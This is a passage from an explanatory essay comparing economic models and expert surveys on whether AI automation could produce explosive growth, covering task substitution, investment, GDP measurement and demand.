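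To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. As machines become cheaper relative to wages, firms automate the next task in line. Research receives a fixed share of output, and firms invest 20% of output in new capital.

They run the model twice. In the slow case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The results below come from the version of 29 March 2026, with σ set to 0.3.

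| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person compared with constant growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Increasing returns, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

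In the fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 (a finite-time singularity) unless some tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year. In the slow case, keeping that 3% human makes no visible difference for 75 years. Whether machines will ever do the last few tasks therefore matters very little for forecasts of the next two decades.

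The dates in the fast case count from 2020, when the simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy start improving as computers have. Growth is 4.2% that year, about twice the long-run American rate, and reaches 9.6% twenty years later, in 2040. If the change began in 2027 instead, growth would reach 9.6% in 2047, and the singularity would come in the late 2060s.

Φ measures how strongly growth reinforces itself. If research spending rises by 1%, output eventually rises by Φ%. That raises the research budget by Φ% too, which starts another round. When Φ is 0.95, each round is a little smaller than the last, so the total gain is finite. When Φ is 2.06, each round is about twice as large as the last, so growth explodes. The explosion still takes 40 years, because machines need that long to work through the hard tasks.

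Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows where Φ comes from:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

They put people's improvement at 0.5% a year and current growth of total output, including population growth, at 3%. The next table applies the formula to other values of σ and of the automation rate, with everything else unchanged. The top row shows the results if automation has been only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

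| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
| 1.7% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 2.06 |
| 4% | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 | 4.61 |

Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Φ as much as raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4%. When σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, even the historical rate of automation eventually leads to an explosion. Estimates of σ for capital and labour range from 0.3 to 0.7, so they are too imprecise to show whether Φ is above or below 1. This uncertainty matters far more for the next century than for the next decade, because growth in the slow case barely changes for 50 years even when Φ is close to 1.

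Later versions have different numbers. In Jones's slides from 1 May, income in the slow case is 15% above trend in 2060 instead of 13%, and growth in the fast case reaches 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor read a version of the paper that combines the 13% growth with a σ of 0.2. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates in his summer article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that automating half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which matches the weak-link formula at σ = 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth, so if the fast case sped up, Jones and Tonetti must have changed other model inputs as well. The fast case has varied more across versions than the slow case, and its growth rates are best read as somewhere around 10%.

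### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the same name, which starts from computing instead of history. Investment pays for chips, better chip designs and better algorithms. These determine how many tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available to do them. The AI workers raise output, and the extra output pays for more investment.

GATE describes substitution with a parameter ρ of −0.65, which is the same as a σ of 0.61. Under the default settings world output grows by 23% in 2027. In their follow-up for Epoch AI, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho call that extremely unlikely, and they added three frictions to see what would slow the model down:

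- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whom AI replaces do not move to other tasks at all.

With all three in place, growth is still 12% a year by the time AI can do 40% of tasks and becomes explosive around full automation.

Part of the reason is the value of σ. Under the weak-link formula, if no workers moved between tasks, unlimited AI work on 40% of tasks would multiply output by 2.2 at σ = 0.61 but by only 1.24 at σ = 0.3. An economy growing 12% a year would use up the larger gain in about seven years and the smaller one in about two. After that, growth would depend on AI learning more tasks.

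The other part is investment. In the default run, the best policy for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, or 24% of world output. The first two frictions reduced this only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They offer several explanations for why actual investment is so much lower, including the unknown cost of robots, and conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI.

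A simpler explanation is that nobody could have turned $25 trillion into chips and data centres in 2025, because the necessary factories and power stations did not exist. Binder's transition model suggests that an economy needs years to shift its production on that scale, even with robots doing the building. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE also does not separately model robotics or the time firms take to adopt a technology. They point out that other omissions bias it towards slower growth, since it leaves out TFP growth and any rapid self-improvement of AI software.

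GATE gives good reason to doubt that idle workers or cautious investors would prevent fast growth by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about physical bottlenecks, because it assumes AI can learn manual tasks once it has enough computing power. Potlogea and Ho recommend optimism, but with only moderate confidence. They think putting the chance of growth above 30% this century at less than 1% is as badly calibrated as putting it at more than 99%.

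### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues cover only cognitive work and only the years to 2030. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* credits the model to the company's Economics team. Charles Jones, the second author, works at Stanford. The paper includes the usual disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and discloses that Claude helped with the research and writing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people expecting a lot from AI, but the paper includes enough of the model for outsiders to check what drives the results.

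The core of the model is a multiplication:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share × tasks AI can affect × how often people use it there × cost saving

In the middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and each use cuts costs by 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Acemoglu's method with these inputs, which are larger than his, gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. The gain is proportional to each input, so if people used AI for only 10% of the work it could do, the gain would fall to 0.8%.

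Yet GDP in this scenario rises by 8.3%, because AI also makes machines more profitable, so investors supply more of them. The model assumes that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases the capital stock by 3%. Korinek and colleagues set this response at half the value used in an earlier long-run study, because the economy in that study takes decades to adjust. If the capital stock did not respond at all by 2030, GDP would rise only by the productivity gain of about 3%.

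In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes this as a scenario where AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task and creates almost no new jobs to replace the ones it takes. By 2030, AI actually does almost half of today's cognitive work, or close to 30% of all the work people do. Research contributes very little to growth because new ideas take decades to accumulate and physical tasks still hold research back. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

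The result depends heavily on new machines. In the published figures, GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and labour receives 45% of it. Total wages are therefore about 1% lower than without AI, while total income from capital is 82% higher. Given the assumed supply response, this implies that the rental price of capital rises by 16% and the capital stock by 56%. By ordinary growth accounting, the additional capital accounts for roughly three quarters of the rise in GDP.

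The model starts with capital worth 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56% increase would cost about two years of GDP on top of normal investment. The scenarios barely diverge before 2027, so most of this capital would have to be added in about three years. All the additional output from AI in those years would pay for perhaps a quarter of it. The rest would have to come from abroad or from people consuming less. Money from abroad would help only if foreign factories could also supply the chips, transformers and generators. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving or distinguish chips from other capital.

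The 15% is therefore best understood as the growth that AI software could support if the physical build-out kept up. A slower build-out would lower it, even if the AI were just as capable. Weak links in physical work would limit growth only later. With the model's σ of 0.5 and its cost shares, free cognitive work could raise output about sevenfold if all cognitive workers moved to other jobs and the capital stock grew in step with output. Only a small part of that increase would have happened by 2030.

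### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Two of the three models do not base the speed of AI automation on historical data. GATE derives it from computing power, and Korinek and colleagues assume it. In their extreme scenario, AI takes over about 10% of the remaining human work each year after 2027. Jones and Tonetti's historical average for the whole economy is 1.7% a year, and the fastest industry they measured, computer manufacturing, reached 4.2%. The measures differ, since Jones and Tonetti count tasks and Korinek and colleagues weight them by wages, but this is far too small a difference to explain the gap in speed.

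Bayesian Investor's main objection to Jones and Tonetti is that the past pace of automation cannot be used to estimate how fast general-purpose AI will automate tasks, because general-purpose AI does not need a separate invention for each one. The blogger says the shift to such AI came about a decade ago, when AI systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's industry data mostly end in 2017 and their economy-wide data end in 2023, so the shift would hardly show up in them.

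The reply is that inventing a machine has rarely been the slowest step. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives examples of how slowly earlier inventions spread and raised productivity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. Intel's microprocessor came out in 1971, but people bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric light and the home computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. Steam engines added 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years, then 0.38% a year for another 20.

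Factories were slow to gain from electricity because they had to reorganise. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes the historian Paul David, who called the move to the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

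These delays can turn a huge gain into moderate growth. A sevenfold rise in output works out to growth of 21% a year over ten years, 10% over twenty and 5% over forty. Korinek himself regards adoption as a major unknown. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), he said that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities improve and how fast they spread.

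Both arguments are partly right, but about different kinds of work. Electricity needed new wires and motors, and firms had to put a personal computer on every desk. AI for office work runs on computers and networks that firms already own, so it can spread much faster, although firms still have to reorganise around it. Jones and Tonetti's data weakly support this, since automation in software has sped up substantially over time, while automation in the whole economy has slowed slightly since 2000. Robots are much more like electric motors, because somebody has to build each one and many workplaces will need a new layout. History is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will take over cognitive work, but a better one for physical work, which explosive growth depends on.

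### Early robots in Jones and Tonetti's model

Bayesian Investor believes that Jones and Tonetti's model would also give growth of at least 30% by 2040 if it assumed capable robots around 2030. The blogger did not run it, but a rough check is possible. Once machines do everything, the AK formula applies, with the machines' own improvement added:

g = s/v − δ + improvement of machines

The table shows annual growth rates for different values of *s*, the share of output invested, assuming that machines can do every task from 2030. The capital-output ratio, *v*, starts at the model's value of 2.5 and falls as machines improve. Depreciation, *δ*, is 5%. Machines improve by 4.1% a year in the slow case and 10% in the fast case, including the 0.5% by which people improve.

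| Machines' improvement | Share of output invested | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% a year | 20% | 7% | 12% |
| 10% a year | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| 4.1% a year | 50% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% a year | 50% | 28% | 81% |

The model produces the blogger's forecast only if robots arrive early and either machines improve as fast as computers have or society invests half its output. The calculation leaves out faster research, which would raise these growth rates, and construction time, energy and the slow spread of robots, which would lower them. The figures for 2030 are the least realistic because robots would not fill every workplace in their first year.

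### The main assumptions side by side

Each effect in the table comes from changing one assumption while holding the others fixed, so the effects can't be added together to get a combined effect. The last row uses the ordinary 4.1% improvement in machines. The sceptical values are those that slow growth, and a particular sceptic may not accept all of them.

| Parameter | Sceptical value | Proponent value | Effect |
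|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.2–0.3 | 0.6 | Unlimited cognitive work, at a third of costs, multiplies output by 1.1–1.2, or by 1.9 |
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points | Growth is still 2.5% in 2075, or output becomes infinite about 40 years after the change |
| Share of human work that AI does by 2030 | 4% | About 30% | US growth in 2030 is below 2.5%, or 15% |
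| Time to adopt AI for all cognitive work | 40 years | 10 years | A sevenfold gain means growth of 5% a year, or 21% |
| Capital added for each 1% rise in its rental price | None by 2030 | 3% | GDP in the middle scenario is 3% higher, or 8.3% |
| Tasks that people must always do | 3% | None | Little difference for decades, then growth fades or explodes |
| Arrival of robots with general human-level skills | 2040s or later | About 2030 | Full automation starts a decade or more later, or soon |
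| Share of output invested after full automation | 20% | 50% | Growth ten years later is 12%, or 34% |

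## Why physical output and measured GDP could diverge

An economy could double its output of physical goods every two years while statisticians recorded GDP growth of only 5%. Binder could therefore be right about physical quantities while Moll and Imas are right about GDP. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* depends on real GDP per head, so the people betting on fast growth could lose even during an industrial explosion.

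### How real GDP weights goods

To measure real growth, statisticians multiply the growth in the quantity of each good by its share of spending, then add up the results. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for consumption:

growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

A good that makes up 20% of spending and whose output grows by 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to measured GDP growth. If the good becomes very cheap, its share of spending can shrink, a case of the Baumol effect, and growth in its output then adds less to GDP growth.

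Suppose machines make goods, whose output grows by 60% a year, and people provide services, whose output grows by 1%. If buyers spend half their money on each, GDP grows by 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 1% = 30.5%. If goods fall to 10% of spending, GDP grows by 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 1% = 6.9%, even though the output of goods still grows by 60% a year.

How quickly this happens depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between goods and services.

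| Goods' share of spending | GDP growth | Years to reach this share, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 18.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 2% | 2.2% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 25 |

At σ = 0.5, by the time the share of goods reaches 10%, their output has risen 9.4-fold and GDP has risen by 89%, or 14% a year on average. If statisticians kept using the first year's prices, they would report a 5.2-fold rise in GDP, or 41% a year, for the same goods and services. Trammell rejects old prices as a solution because, if somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, today's juice prices would imply a vast economy even though people would have gained only free juice.

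Physical output and measured GDP have already diverged in farming. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that doubling agricultural productivity again would barely raise GDP.

Statisticians also have to measure quality. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains that world output can double through more things or through more valuable ones. To account for quality, statisticians use "hedonic" adjustment, which treats a computer, for example, as a set of characteristics and tracks the price of the same set over time. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) cites the official American price index for computers, which fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although the price shoppers paid per machine did not fall that much.

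American spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year, according to the newsletter *Import AI 459*. Computing capacity more than tripled each year, and better algorithms got more out of each chip. Better quality adjustment would raise the measured growth of AI output, but $219 billion is only about 0.7% of American GDP, so even very fast growth in AI output gets a small weight in GDP growth.

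Investment limits how far the two measures can diverge. GDP includes the machines and buildings that firms buy, as well as household consumption. Suppose firms spend 20% of GDP on machine-made equipment, the quantity of that equipment grows by 60% a year, and households spend the other 80% on services that grow by 1%. GDP then grows by 12.8% a year, well above Moll and Imas's baseline.

Measured GDP could therefore stay low during an industrial explosion only if investment shrank as a share of GDP. That could happen even if factories reinvested half of what they made, because machines would become very cheap relative to human services. If all physical goods made up 10% of spending, reinvesting half of them would amount to only 5% of GDP. Investment's share is unlikely to shrink at the start, though, because the early price rise that Binder expects for physical goods would give them more weight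 in GDP. Physical output and GDP would diverge later, once machines were plentiful.

### New goods

New goods can lower measured growth even though they make people better off. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and whose output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People who already have plenty of food spend more and more on music, so GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although nobody has less food.

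If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further, ending up lower than if nobody had ever invented them, even though the economy would have the same food. Real GDP therefore depends on the order of events. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell describes two economies that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025 but introduce the microwave and the iPhone at different times in between. Even with perfect measurement, statisticians could record different growth for them. The problem disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and the share of income they spend on each good doesn't depend on how rich they are.

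A simpler problem is that GDP leaves out much of the value of free software. Economists can fix this with surveys that ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product. Adding these missing benefits doesn't remove the dependence on order.

In Trammell's most extreme model, each good eventually becomes free, and people then spend their money on goods that are still scarce. GDP growth stays constant forever. He compares this to books. Anyone can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* online, but readers spend their money on new titles. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain the steady growth of rich economies.

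The model proves only that prosperity can explode without an explosion in GDP. Trammell considers far faster GDP growth just as possible. The middle half of his probability distribution for peak growth in a fully automated economy runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. Such a wide range gives little support to a forecast of either 5% or 30% growth.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

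Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10–15 years requires all of the following:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The requirement for automated research is too strong, because fast growth depends on it at ordinary rates of saving but not at very high ones. In the AK example with a machine workforce and no new technology, output grew 11.7% a year when people reinvested half of it, but only 1.7% when they reinvested 20%.

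Cyber incidents alone would have to be enormous to keep growth in single digits. In the same model, attacks that destroyed 1% of all capital each year would lower growth by one percentage point, because they act like extra depreciation. Disruption that removed a steady 5% of output would lower growth from 11.7% to 10.8% if people reinvested half of what remained. Attacks could do more harm by scaring firms away from automating.

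Fast automation affects both physical output and GDP. The gap between them depends most on the conditions about spending and buyers, because those conditions depend on what people want.

### Human services and scarce inputs

If people spend most of their income on things that machines do not make, GDP growth can stay low even when factory output grows quickly. Suppose human services grow by 1% a year. For GDP to grow by 10% a year, automated output has to grow by 19% if it accounts for half of spending, 46% if it accounts for a fifth, and 91% if it accounts for a tenth.

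Moll and Imas mention three kinds of spending that could make physical output and measured GDP diverge: messy jobs that resist automation, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and "relational" goods, whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

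His main evidence is how spending changes as people get richer. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising incomes explain over 75% of the historical shift of activity among farming, manufacturing and services, while changes in relative prices explain only about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. If this pattern continues, the share of manufactured goods will fall faster than in the table above, which accounts only for prices.

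Imas also reports an experiment, with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-generated print by only 21%. This is decent evidence that people value human origin in art, but weak evidence about nursing or teaching. The premiums are also small compared with the price cuts that full automation of services could bring. If a machine nurse cost a tenth as much as a human one, a buyer who would pay 44% extra for a unique print might still choose the machine.

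In a reply to Imas's essay, Trammell argued that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, but they spend almost nothing on human performers because inventors kept creating other things to buy. What billionaires buy today may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are that rich.

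Cheap goods can also replace expensive services. Coey (2025) argues that a large productivity gap between two sectors creates strong incentives to find such substitutes. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that those who expect people to refuse AI-made goods and services may be underestimating how good the AI would be. Both arguments are strongest where customers want a result, such as a correct diagnosis or a clean house, and weaker for childcare or religious ministry, where many people want another person present.

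Human services will probably take a rising share of spending, but it is hard to say how much of that spending will go to services that machines cannot provide. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in the more relational sectors, which include education, care and hospitality, but many of their tasks have nothing to do with human company.

Some physical things would stay scarce even if machines did every job. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets. As everything else got cheaper, people would bid up the prices of these things and spend a growing share of their money on them, while their quantity stayed the same. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, including raw materials and the human touch, permanently holds back GDP before its growth has risen more than tenfold.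 If governments banned people from renting out beaches, the beaches would drop out of the statistics and measured growth would rise, but people would be worse off.

### Who would buy the output

Robots don't buy what they make, so demand has to come from people. Imas has described how demand could collapse if automation cuts wages, displaced workers can't afford the output, and the owners of the machines already have all they want. He now thinks this less likely, because people also buy things for status, and that desire is very hard to satisfy. But if the owners spend on handmade suits and private chefs, they support human jobs without buying much more from automated factories.

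There is plenty of unmet need for physical goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting goods that do not exist yet. If output doubled every two years, it would grow tenfold in under seven years. Unmet need could therefore sustain explosive growth for a while, but not for several decades without new things to buy.

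Poor households also need money to buy what they need. Exports let one country sell more than its own people want, but the world as a whole has no one to export to. Foreign customers would have to pay with raw materials, income from assets they own or borrowed money, unless rich countries gave the goods away.

Investment creates demand too, since building robot factories requires steel, motors and power stations. Investors could keep investing for years if they expected large profits. Eventually, though, a factory has to produce something that people or governments will pay for, even if it first makes machines for other factories.

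Military competition could create demand without household customers. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. Governments might buy weapons for as long as their rivals did, and those purchases count towards GDP. This is the most convincing answer to the claim that demand would run out, though it is also the least attractive, because GDP could grow explosively while living standards hardly changed.

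The factories could also make new goods. But according to Trammell, new goods start out expensive, and producers may increase their output more slowly than that of established goods. Making new goods could therefore keep the factories running and still hold down measured growth.

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle makes the broadest version of the demand argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). She argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, not from what a technology can do, and that future growth depends on solving problems that are still unsolved and whose solutions people value.

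Coyle's examples are printing and electricity. A scribe took about two years to finish an illuminated manuscript, and Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year. A hundredfold rise over 50 years would be growth of almost 10% a year, while world output was growing by well under 1%. Today printing is 0.5% of British GDP and electricity generation about 2%, although the economy could not work without either. Coyle expects AI's share to fall in the same way and value to move towards human relationships.

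Coyle is right that a technology's share of GDP is a poor measure of its importance, and that forecasters pay too little attention to what people will want. But her examples don't show that growth must stay low while that share is falling. In the two-good example, GDP grew by an average of 14% a year as the share of goods fell from 50% to 10%. Printing presses and power stations could not teach, diagnose or care for people. If AI can do those things, and people accept it, some of the spending that moves away from manufactured goods will go to other things that machines provide. Her argument also does not affect Binder's figures for physical output, since he does not claim that the output would keep its value.

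### Regulation and political choice

Regulation can hold back actual production, not just how statisticians measure it. Governments could require a human doctor or driver, refuse permits for power stations, or ban general-purpose robots. Growth models often leave this out. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises Epoch AI's GATE model for ignoring regulatory, legal and social frictions, which may matter most for predicting what will happen.

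Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but that stopping one would be very hard. If one American state banned robots, firms would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country. The temptation to allow robots would also last, because any country that did so would be far richer within a few years.

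This argument is persuasive over a century but much less so over 15 years, because a small permissive country would take time to affect the world. Suppose a country with 1% of world output has already automated its industry and doubles its output every 20 months, while everyone else grows by 3% a year. World growth would reach 30% in about 12 years, or in three or four if the country began with a quarter of world output. The decisions of the United States and China therefore matter far more than whether a small permissive country exists.

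Small countries would also depend on the large ones, because they would need advanced chips, machine tools and probably foreign ore, and their suppliers could refuse to sell. Binder himself mentions that the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Power stations and chip factories are also hard to hide, so an agreement to limit them would be easier to check than one on software.

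Trammell finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation would hold growth back for two or three decades. In the Epoch AI interview, he suggested that people might become rich enough to prefer a safe and stable world to even faster growth. He thought military competition would push towards faster growth and that such considerations roughly cancelled out, so he gave even odds that growth would go far beyond ten times today's rate.

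Military competition would also push governments to relax some rules much more than others. A government that feared falling behind its rivals would want factories, mines, power stations and drones, but would have little military reason to let machines replace teachers, nurses or judges. Countries might therefore lift their limits on industrial robots first and keep requiring people in licensed professions for much longer. Physical output could then grow explosively while the protected services took a rising share of spending and held down GDP growth.

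## What surveys and bets reveal about the source of disagreement

Someone who forecasts 3% growth may doubt that AI will ever do most human work, or may expect it to but still think the economy will hardly speed up. A single growth figure combines both judgements, so published forecasts don't show which one the two sides disagree about.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two by asking for growth forecasts under fixed assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI's abilities by the end of 2030. An ability counts only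 if AI matches people on cost and reliability, but it need not be widely used.

| Scenario | Office work AI can do | Physical work robots can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | Do dishes as fast as people; drive anywhere people can | 47% |
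| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers | Assist in any home or factory in the world | 14% |

The next table gives each group's median forecast of American GDP growth, averaged over the five years leading up to the date. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | 2030, overall forecast | 2050, overall forecast | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
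|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, every group expects faster growth, but no group's median is near 30%. Even the AI experts' median of 5.3% is close to Moll and Imas's baseline, though the median AI expert gives a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

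The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario looks even lower when expressed as a level of GDP, with American GDP in 2050 only 25% larger than in their overall forecast. The weak-link formula gives a gain of 19% from unlimited cognitive work alone, at σ = 0.3 and with no workers changing jobs. The comparison is rough because the overall forecast already includes some gains from AI, but it suggests that the typical economist expects either that robots able to work in any factory will add very little or that firms will take decades to use them.

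Their other answers suggest that they expect slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, while superforecasters expect only 33% in 2050. Consistent with the Baumol effect, economists also expect the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8% by 2050, and the share in care and service jobs to rise from 46% to 57%.

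### How far the rapid scenario is from full automation

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, and robots "assist" in factories without necessarily running them. If machines could do 80% of all work without limit and people moved to the other 20%, output could rise tenfold at σ = 0.3 and 25-fold at σ = 0.5. Over 20 years, that would mean annual growth of 12% and 17%, respectively. The remaining human tasks could therefore keep growth below 30% a year, but they do not explain a forecast of 3.5%.

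The scenario also does not specify how many robots exist. If there were 100,000 humanoid robots in 2030 and the number doubled every two years, they would not equal the world's manual workforce in number until about 2057. An economist could therefore accept the scenario and still expect too few robots to matter much by 2050.

Karger and colleagues read respondents' written explanations and found that those who departed from the scenario most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Their forecasts are therefore for a world with less physical automation than the scenario describes. The survey closed in February 2026, before that autumn's gains in robot control, so some of them might answer differently now.

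For these reasons, 3.5% is not the economists' forecast for a fully automated economy. The survey does not test Binder's claim that people who forecast slow growth implicitly deny full automation.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Tom Cunningham, who compiled the 14 published forecasts, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They combine the slow and moderate scenarios into one, which leaves two. The total variance is then

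total = average variance within the scenarios + p(1 − p) × (μ_rapid − μ_other)²

Here *p* is the probability of the rapid scenario, and each *μ* is the average growth forecast in one scenario. The last term is the variance between scenarios. They then split each part into the uncertainty that individual forecasters express and the disagreement among forecasters.

| Source of variance in economists' GDP forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
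|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about AI progress.

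Two other results support this. Economists who thought rapid progress was more likely gave only slightly higher overall growth forecasts than their colleagues. In February 2026, a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were nearly the same.

But the result depends on the economists expecting AI to have little effect on growth. With *p* at 14%, the between-scenario share of about 5% implies that rapid progress raises their average growth forecast for 2030 by about one percentage point. If it raised the forecast by ten points and nothing else changed, 85% of the variance would lie between the scenarios.

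A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving from 6.7% to 20% raises a forecaster's overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points if they expect rapid AI to add one point to growth, but by 3.6 points if they expect it to add 27. Beliefs about AI progress therefore affect growth forecasts far more among people who think rapid AI would cause explosive growth, and the survey included few of them.

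Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. That is a normal precaution, but some experts forecast growth well above the cap, and this dispute is about those forecasts. The researchers also acknowledge that people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI systems, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may actually be about AI. They think this effect is small.

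Cunningham and Karger and colleagues are probably both right about the people they studied. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including two that assume AI automates nearly everything, and found that they make vastly different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions of AI, and most respondents still expected ordinary growth. The main reservation is that when respondents assumed, without saying so, that robots would take longer to become capable, the calculation counted this as a disagreement about economics rather than technology.

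### How often physical limits come up

To explain why powerful AI would raise growth so little, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. They cited physical limits repeatedly but less often than adoption, mainly shortages of energy and chips and the time it takes to build data centres.

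These are limits on running AI. A shortage of manual workers, which is central to the weak-link argument, is not among the leading reasons. Coey attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to economists' belief in weak links. That explanation fits the growth models better than the survey, although the shift towards service jobs suggests that many economists were thinking of something similar.

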